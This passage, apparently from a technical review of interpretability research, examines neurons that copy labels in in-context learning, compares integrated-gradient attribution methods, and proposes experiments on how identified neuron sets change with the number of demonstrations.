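They tested the communities on another ten million prompts, using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far an ablation changed the next-token probabilities. If the model was originally certain of a token and the ablation lowers its probability to q, the divergence is −ln q. A community explains a prompt within a chosen set of layers if it passes three tests:

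| Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required divergence | Equivalent q if the model was certain |
|---|---|---|
| The community | At least 0.7 | At most 0.50 |
| Everything except the always-important neurons | At least 0.7 | At most 0.50 |
| Everything except the community and the always-important neurons | At most 0.2 | At least 0.82 |

The first test shows that the prediction depends on the community, and the second shows that it depends on the feed-forward neurons in these layers. The third shows that the community can substitute for those neurons. At least one community passed all three tests on 10.3 percent of prompts. In a smaller experiment, the figure was 9.9 percent for the real communities and 2.9 percent when the researchers shuffled neurons between communities.

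One of these communities copies names from the prompt. It has seven neurons in four layers between layers 23 and 27. In one example, a text about malware mentions the file "Delta.exe" and later tells the reader to "check the". The intact model predicts "Delta" next with a probability that rounds to 1. Without the seven neurons, it predicts "location" with a probability of 0.85.

These neurons don't copy the name by themselves. The third test switches off other feed-forward neurons only in the chosen layers, so every attention head still works and can bring "Delta" to the last position. Shilov and colleagues suggest the community may work alongside induction heads, but they did not test this.

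A language model sorted 5,281 communities by function. One of its labels is "in-context copy", for communities that repeat a name, term, acronym or attribute from the prompt. The paper doesn't give the number or typical size of communities with this label, only figures for the broader class of retrieval and computation, which also includes arithmetic and factual recall. That class contains 3.7 percent of the communities, or about 195, so fewer than that are labelled as copying. The label may also miss some copying, because the model's instructions gave priority to categories such as computer code. For example, a community that repeats the name of an HTML tag to close it counts as code.

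The importance of single neurons varied greatly between communities. Six neurons help the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. With the other feed-forward neurons in their layers turned off, removing any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. In the copying community, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model was originally certain of a word, these divergences would mean that it gave the word a probability of 95 percent before the neuron was removed and less than 0.1 percent after.

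Testing one neuron at a time could therefore find the main neuron in the copying community but miss all six neurons in the other community. However, the copying result comes from a model in which most neurons in those four layers are already turned off. In the intact model, some of those neurons might compensate for the missing one.

The example also concerns useful copying, since "Delta" is a sensible continuation. Running vowel prompts with the seven neurons turned off would show whether those neurons also promote wrong labels. If they did, removing them would reduce copying errors but damage retrieval, whereas pruning in Ali and colleagues' study largely left retrieval intact.

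The method scores and ablates neurons only at the last token, so it would miss neurons that affect copying through their activity at earlier positions. These could include the first-layer neurons that Ali and colleagues pruned in several models.

### Integrated gradients inside a model

Sundararajan and colleagues defined integrated gradients for a model's inputs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe three ways that researchers have since applied the method to internal units. Let y be a unit's value and F the target. The points x₀ to xₙ lie on a straight line from the baseline input to the actual input, and y₀ to yₙ are the unit's values at those points. The three scores are approximately

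$$\text{Conductance}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\right|_{x_i}(y_i-y_{i-1})$$

$$\text{IG-inputs}=(y_n-y_0)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\right|_{x_i}$$

$$\text{IG-activations}=(y_n-y_0)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\right|_{x_n,\;y=y_0+\frac{i}{n}(y_n-y_0)}$$

Conductance changes the input step by step and weights each gradient by how much the unit changes at that step. IG-inputs uses the same steps but averages the gradients first, as if the unit changed at a constant rate. IG-activations keeps the actual input fixed and changes the unit's value directly.

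For example, suppose the input x is how strongly a head has fetched a wrong label. A neuron's activation y is 0 until x reaches 0.5, then rises linearly to 1 at x = 1, so y = max(0, 2x − 1). If the wrong label's lead over the true answer is x · y, the gradient of that lead with respect to the neuron's activation is x.

As x goes from 0 to 1, so does the lead. Conductance attributes 0.75 of the lead to the neuron, because x averages 0.75 while the neuron's activation is rising. The other 0.25 is the part of the head's effect that does not pass through the neuron's activation. IG-inputs averages x over the whole path, including the half where the neuron is off, and gives 0.5. IG-activations holds x at 1 and gives 1.

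Ali and colleagues' formula is a form of IG-activations with a baseline of zero. In this example it attributes the entire lead to the neuron, although the lead would also disappear without the head. A copying neuron can therefore score high even when a head is just as necessary.

### Comparing the attribution methods

Arora, Wu and colleagues call conductance arguably the most principled of the three, but did not test it. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reports the comparison, using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes the task of giving the right name after a sentence about Mary and John.

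The benchmark ranks a model's heads and feed-forward blocks by their scores. It keeps a growing share of the highest-ranked components and replaces the others with their values from a contrasting prompt. It then plots the fraction of the right answer's logit lead that remains against the share of components kept, and reports the area under this curve. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Recovering the full lead at every share would score about 1, and a score above that means the kept components favour the right answer more than the whole model does.

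The researchers also tested their own method, Matryoshka attribution, which learns the ranking. At each training step, it randomly chooses how many components to keep, partly replaces the lower-ranked ones, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the right answer. The table shows scores on the name task and the average over all 12 combinations of model and task.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of 12 |
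|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG-inputs, 5 steps | 1.29 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Conductance, 5 steps | 1.37 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| IG-inputs, 10 steps | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Matryoshka | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.81 | 2.22 | 2.06 |

Conductance and IG-inputs performed almost equally on average. The number of integration steps mattered far more than the choice of method. In Qwen, both rankings were no better than random with five steps but good with ten. Thirty steps brought no further gain. Ali and colleagues used 20, which would be enough on this benchmark but may not be for single neurons.

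In a separate comparison, Arora, Wu and colleagues tested methods for ranking the connections between components in Llama-3.1. IG-activations had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.74 for a random ranking. Both IG methods had an error of 0.01 on the name task, so the difference between them comes from other tasks.

None of these results identifies neurons that help a model repeat the right name, because only whole heads and blocks were ranked on the name task. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested neurons on verb agreement and arithmetic instead. Over these eight tasks, Matryoshka attribution averaged about 6.2 and ten-step integrated gradients about 1.5. But integrated gradients did slightly better, 0.60 against 0.56, on a second measure that gives more weight to small sets and counts how often the right answer stays ahead. Matryoshka attribution's high scores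 come partly from removing neurons that oppose the right answer, which does not make it better at finding a small set of neurons sufficient to produce that answer.

On the benchmark's standard tasks, the methods agreed more about attention heads than about feed-forward blocks. A head that several methods rank highly is therefore a safer candidate than a block that only one ranks highly. The same caution probably applies to the neurons inside these blocks.

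Gradients still help to find neurons. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, their communities explained 2.7 percent of prompts, about as many as shuffled communities did. For verb agreement, Arora, Wu and colleagues reproduced nearly all of Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the right verb form with about 200 neurons. Their method, RelP, multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient in a simplified model that treats the non-linear steps as constants. RelP found smaller sufficient sets than their version of integrated gradients and needed one gradient computation instead of ten.

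### Ablating heads and neurons together

An attention head that copies a label and neurons that increase or reduce that label's lead over other answers can both cause the same copying error. Removing either could change the answer, so ablating them separately cannot show whether the neurons depend on the head.

An experiment could show this by comparing four conditions: everything on, only the neurons off, only the heads off, and both off. The table gives hypothetical values for the copied label's logit minus the true answer's logit.

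| Role of the neurons | All on | Neurons off | Heads off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify what the heads fetch | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Restrain what the heads fetch | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Promote the label independently | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Back up the heads | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Comparing the neurons' effect with the attention heads on and off shows how the neurons depend on the heads. Neurons that amplify or weaken a label the heads retrieve have no effect once the heads are off. Independent neurons have the same effect in both cases, and backup neurons have an effect only when the heads are off. Doan and colleagues ablated repetition neurons and induction heads together, but they measured recall, which can hide these patterns.

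The ablation has to cover both token and concept heads, because if only one kind is ablated, the other could still supply the label. Replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with many different labels, as Dahiya and Blondin did with names, would remove the particular label without inserting another. Ablating random heads and neurons from the same layers would serve as the control.

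The four conditions do not show which component acts first. Early neurons that make labels easier for the heads to find would produce the same pattern as late neurons that amplify what the heads have retrieved, because in both cases the neurons have no effect without the heads. Switching the neurons off only at the last token would distinguish these cases, because it would remove the effect of late amplifiers but not that of early neurons that act on the labels.

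## How the identified set depends on prompt length and number of examples

Ali and colleagues scored neurons only on two-shot prompts, then pruned the same neurons in prompts with one to 64 demonstrations, so it is unclear whether a search with more demonstrations would return the same list. Evidence that pruning still works in longer prompts does not settle this, because different sets of neurons can produce similar gains. A change in how often a model copies would not show that the list had changed either, since the same neurons could be responsible throughout.

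### Copying errors with one to four demonstrations

In a single run, Ali and colleagues measured what share of vowel-counting errors were copying errors at each of four prompt lengths. The last row of the table gives the share expected from a model that never copies.

| | 1-shot | 2-shot | 3-shot | 4-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 57% | 67% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B | 84% | 50% | 69% | 79% |
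| OPT-350M | 23% | 78% | 81% | 87% |
| Average of nine models | 81% | 54% | 69% | 78% |
| Chance level | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% |

The earlier chance calculation for two labels extends to n labels. If the labels are all different and all wrong, a wrong count picked at random matches one of them with probability n/7. With seven such demonstrations, the prompt would contain every wrong count, so every error would qualify as a copying error.

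Part of the rise from two to four demonstrations is therefore expected without any copying. To estimate how much, suppose that a share c of errors comes from copying and that the rest are random wrong counts. The observed share s is then

$$s = c + (1-c)\,\frac{n}{7}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{s - n/7}{1 - n/7}$$

For GPT-2 Small, c is 39 percent with two demonstrations, 42 percent with three and 38 percent with four, so the apparent rise disappears. In Llama-3-8B, c still rises, from 30 to 51 percent. The nine-model average rises from 35 to 48 percent, but individual models differ widely. OPT-1.3B rises from 13 to 53 percent, while OPT-125M falls from 52 to 25 percent.

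These estimates assume that all counts are equally likely. If the words had only one to four vowels, three different labels would cover every wrong count, and the chance level would be 100 percent. A model that sometimes answers with a word or a number above eight would match the labels less often than n/7. The published rules for choosing labels describe only the two-shot prompts. If labels could repeat in longer prompts, the chance level with four demonstrations would be about 46 percent instead of 57.

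Chance cannot explain the fall from one demonstration to two, because the chance level rises. One possible reason is that a single demonstration fits both vowel counting and the rule "always answer 2", and a second demonstration with a different label rules out "always answer 2". OPT-350M rises instead, from 23 to 78 percent, but with one run per model, it is hard to know whether that is a real exception.

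Copying errors can also make up a larger share of a model's errors without the model copying more often. If GPT-2 Small got 80 of 100 prompts wrong with two demonstrations and 60 wrong with four, the published shares would give 45 copying errors with two demonstrations and 44 with four. Ali and colleagues do not report the total number of errors on this task.

### Pruning the two-shot neurons in longer prompts

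Ali and colleagues tested Bloom-560M and OPT-350M on the linguistic tasks with 1 to 64 demonstrations to see whether pruning helps beyond a few. The pruned models did better than the unpruned ones across this range, but the gap gradually narrowed with more demonstrations. In Bloom-560M, most of the benefit came with 1 to 20 demonstrations.

The narrowing does not start at once. Averaging the published results for the five linguistic tasks gives these gains from pruning, in percentage points:

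| Model | 1-shot | 2-shot | 3-shot | 4-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom-560M | 7.2 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| OPT-350M | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Bloom-560M gains most with two demonstrations, the number used in the search for neurons, but OPT-350M does not. There is therefore little sign that the list of neurons is tuned to two-shot prompts.

Ali and colleagues interpret the narrowing gap as evidence that "copying bias naturally diminishes with increased examples". In their vowel-counting figures, however, copying errors make up a larger share of all errors with four demonstrations than with two. The number of copying errors could still fall if total errors fell fast enough. But the gap could also narrow because other neurons take over the copying in long prompts and are missing from the two-shot list. Counting copying errors at 32 and 64 demonstrations, before and after pruning, would help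 distinguish these explanations. If many copying errors remained after pruning, the list would be incomplete for prompts of that length.

The pruned units in the Mamba models take only the current token as input, so a unit has the same value at a given token in a one-shot prompt as in a 64-shot prompt. Its score could still change with the number of demonstrations, because later layers may use that value differently.

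Retrieval tests such as RULER, on which pruning made little difference up to 128,000 tokens, vary length but not the number of demonstrations.

### Repetition neurons with five and ten demonstrations

Doan and colleagues used looping text with no demonstrations to identify repetition neurons, then zeroed the same neurons in five-shot and ten-shot prompts. Their results show whether the effect of zeroing a fixed set of neurons changes with the number of demonstrations. The table gives the percentage-point change in recall on pattern items.

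| Pattern | Late neurons off, 5-shot | Late neurons off, 10-shot | Heads off, 5-shot | Heads off, 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XHXH | −58 | −43 | −64 | −77 |
| VDDD | −65 | −56 | −72 | −77 |
| XBVBX | −53 | −68 | −58 | −75 |
| Fruit, animal | −36 | −38 | −42 | −53 |
| Vegetable, vehicle | −41 | −59 | −45 | −63 |

The loss from removing the neurons shows no consistent trend. It averages 51 points with five demonstrations and 53 with ten, shrinking in two tasks and growing in three. The loss from removing the induction heads grows in all five tasks. Removing the heads also raises recall on the other items, but by less in ten-shot prompts, so the average loss in overall accuracy rises from about 12 points to 25. The model apparently depends more on these heads when it has more demonstrations to compare.

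The balance of labels may have changed along with the number of demonstrations. In Doan and colleagues' sample XHXH prompts, four of the five demonstrations in the shorter prompt have the label Foo, compared with six of the ten in the longer one. A model biased towards the most common label would be more likely to answer Foo in the shorter prompt. If this difference is typical, it could affect the comparison for both neurons and heads.

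Their other tests compare prompts with five demonstrations and prompts with none. On SST-2, zeroing the late neurons of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the F1 score with five demonstrations but left it almost unchanged with none (0.891 before and 0.894 after), as one would expect if the neurons mattered only when there are examples to use. The translation results don't fit that explanation, because zeroing the neurons also lowered BLEU scores without demonstrations. The loss was larger without demonstrations than with five for Czech (12.0 points against 4.0) and German (6.7 against 3.6), but smaller for Chinese (5.8 against 8.2). The prompts without demonstrations also included an extra instruction, so these differences may not be due to the demonstrations alone.

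### The number of texts and the length of the window

Hiraoka and Inui repeated their search for repetition neurons in Gemma-2B with 50 to 5,000 looping texts, and separately with windows of 5 to 50 tokens on each side of the point where the loop begins. The number of texts hardly changed how the top 0.5 percent of neurons were distributed across layers. The window size did change the distribution, which looked roughly stable only for windows of 15 tokens or more. Neurons found with a window of 10 or 15 tokens had the strongest effect, both in stopping loops when zeroed and in causing them when boosted.

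In this work, window length is the closest parallel to the number of demonstrations. If the repeated passage is ten tokens long, a ten-token window from the start of the loop covers only the second copy, while a 50-token window runs to the end of the sixth. A long window therefore gives more weight to neurons that respond late in a loop, when the model has seen many copies. Hiraoka and Inui zeroed the neurons from the start of each loop, which may be why the neurons from shorter windows worked better.

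They infer from the stable distribution over layers that small and large collections of texts yield a similar set of neurons. This is probably true, since even 50 texts with a 30-token window give 1,500 activations on each side of the starting point. But a stable distribution over layers does not show that the sets are similar. Each layer of Gemma-2B has 16,384 neurons, so two searches could each return 400 neurons from the last layer and share only about ten, the number expected by chance.

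*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, selecting 200 neurons for each of three tasks: refusing a request, naming capitals and verb agreement. The neurons were concentrated in the same layers before and after tuning, but the two lists shared only 17 to 58 neurons (8.5 to 29 percent). A histogram of layers can therefore hide a large change in which neurons are selected. These figures don't indicate how much a list would change with the prompt, because tuning changes the model's weights and adding demonstrations does not.

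### Circuits that change with the prompt

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) compared the circuits behind individual prompts. A circuit is the set of components and connections that produce an answer. They used the same two-name task as Dahiya and Blondin, varying the order of the names and using 15 different wordings. For each prompt, they started from the components that directly favoured the right name and traced back what had caused each attention head to attend where it did. They then measured how many connections the circuits for different prompts shared.

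The circuits fell into clear groups, which differed between models. In GPT-2 Small, they divided by the order of the names, and wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups according to the wording. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching each template separately.

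If copying circuits vary in this way, a neuron search that averages over mixed prompts could combine several mechanisms and might miss a neuron that matters a great deal in one kind of prompt but not in others. A longer vowel prompt has more demonstrations than a short one, more possible label orders, and more distance between the first label and the query.

Franco and colleagues also found that one head in GPT-2 Small helps supply the right name in both name orders but uses different inputs for each. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head uses a signal from earlier heads that marks "Kelly" as the second item of a pair. When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These descriptions of the inputs come from a language model, so they are tentative, but the inputs differed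 markedly between the two orders. Two searches could therefore return identical lists of neurons even though those neurons respond to different information in each case.

### Existing measurements of overlap

No published study appears to have compared the sets of copying neurons, or of repetition neurons, found with different numbers of demonstrations. The nearest evidence comes from *Sharing Matters* (2024), which studies how neurons respond to the same content in different languages. It found that four types of neurons had almost identical activation patterns with zero, two, four and six demonstrations in a task where a fact is edited in English and tested in other languages, although accuracy improved. This suggests that demonstrations need not activate new neurons. But the task does not test copying, and each of the four broad types could contain different neurons at different prompt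 lengths even if the patterns are similar.

There is more evidence on overlap between tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, used four sets of questions to search for the individual residual stream coordinates that contribute most to correct reasoning. They call these coordinates neurons, but they are not feed-forward neurons. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared members divided by the combined size of the two lists. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for random lists. The observed range corresponds to Jaccard indices of about 0.33 to 0.53, so Dice and Jaccard values should not be compared directly.

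Li and colleagues also varied the number of questions used in the search, but judged the result only by accuracy. Strengthening the selected coordinates raised accuracy on school mathematics from 82.4 percent to 82.8 with one search question, 83.2 with ten and 83.6 with 500. These differences are so small that many of the selected coordinates could have changed without visibly affecting accuracy.

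*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares the top 3 percent of attention heads across seven datasets. Induction heads and heads that help the model recognize which labels are possible overlapped more between datasets than heads for determining which label fits the query. By analogy, a neuron that makes any label more prominent might appear on every list of identified neurons, while one that responds to a failed attempt at counting might appear only for some tasks or prompt lengths.

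### Repeating the search at different prompt lengths

Researchers could test this dependence by running the copying search with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. The search should use the same query words each time and build longer prompts by adding demonstrations to shorter ones, so that changes in the identified set don't simply reflect different words. The target should also stay the same, unlike in the printed formula, which counts the true answer once per demonstration.

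Vowel counting in its present form has too few labels for the longer prompts. With eight possible counts there are only seven wrong labels, so eight demonstrations must either repeat a label or include the right one. Repeating two labels throughout, such as 2 and 5, would keep the chance level at 29 percent from two demonstrations onwards. But sixteen demonstrations labelled only 2 or 5 would be good evidence that no other answer is possible. The antonym task avoids this problem because sixteen demonstrations can easily have sixteen different labels. Running both tasks would show whether the result depends on the number of available labels.

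The effect of prompt length has to be tested separately from the number of examples, because every added demonstration also makes the prompt longer. If a vowel demonstration takes about five tokens, a 16-shot prompt is about 70 tokens longer than a two-shot prompt. Adding 70 tokens of filler text to the two-shot prompt would make the lengths match without adding labels. Filler before the first demonstration would move the whole task to a later position, while filler just before the query word would move that word farther from the labels. The filler should contain no digits or colons, because the model might treat them as part of another demonstration.

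The next step is to compare the lists. Two random lists that each contain k percent of a layer have an expected Jaccard index of about

$$\frac{k}{200-k}$$

as *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* also notes. For 5 percent this gives the earlier figure of 0.026, or about eight shared neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Small. Chance would usually produce between 3 and 13.

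The cut-off can affect the comparison. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) compares a fixed list of the heads that retrieve information from a prompt with the heads that do so at particular moments. The Jaccard index between the two sets fell as the fixed list grew from 20 to 100 heads. Comparing copying neurons at cut-offs of 1, 5 and 10 percent, and comparing the complete rankings, would show whether the result depends on the cut-off. The comparison should cover every layer, in case the searches would lead to pruning different layers.

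Tied scores are a less obvious problem because they can make two sets look more similar than they are. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes two versions of a model whose top ten heads had a Jaccard index of 0.67. Many heads had the same score, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list. When the researchers chose among tied heads at random, the index fell to about 0.03. A program that always takes the lowest-numbered neuron in a tie could likewise make two searches for copying neurons appear to agree.

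Two searches with the same number of demonstrations will not return identical lists of neurons, because they use different prompts. Measuring this noise requires several searches at each prompt length. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) similarly separates variation in circuits from resampling the data and variation from changing the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* draws four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compares every pair of resulting circuits. Four copying searches at each length would give six pairs of searches to compare within a length and sixteen between any two lengths.

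The table shows how to interpret some hypothetical Jaccard indices.

| Two 2-shot searches | Two 16-shot searches | 2-shot against 16-shot | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | The number of demonstrations hardly matters |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | The list changes with the number of demonstrations |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | The 16-shot search is too noisy to tell |

The last case is plausible. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, finds that the overlap between repeated searches rises steadily with the number of examples they use. The copying search keeps only prompts on which the model copies. If the model copies less often in longer prompts, the 16-shot search will have fewer prompts to work with, which alone would make its lists less stable. Each search should therefore use the same number of copied answers.

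*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) illustrates why the comparison should include random lists of the same size. It scores the instability of circuits in GPT-2 Small from their average overlap, with lower scores for more similar circuits. The real circuits scored 0.27, which would be hard to interpret without the score of 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

The experiment would take little compute. Running four searches at each of five prompt lengths, with 300 prompts per search, would require scoring 6,000 prompts. At the speed Dai and colleagues reported for BERT, about 1.5 seconds per prompt, this would take about two and a half hours in GPT-2 Small. 16-shot prompts would take somewhat longer to score.

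A difference between the lists would still need a causal test. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) takes neurons found with one combination of instruction, demonstrations and answer format and evaluates them with others. A similar test for copying would prune the neurons on each list at every prompt length and count the remaining copying errors. Neurons that appear on only one list would be the most informative. If pruning the neurons unique to the 16-shot list reduced copying in 16-shot prompts but not in two-shot prompts, and pruning random neurons from the same layer had no such effect, the model would be using partly different neurons to copy when it has more examples.
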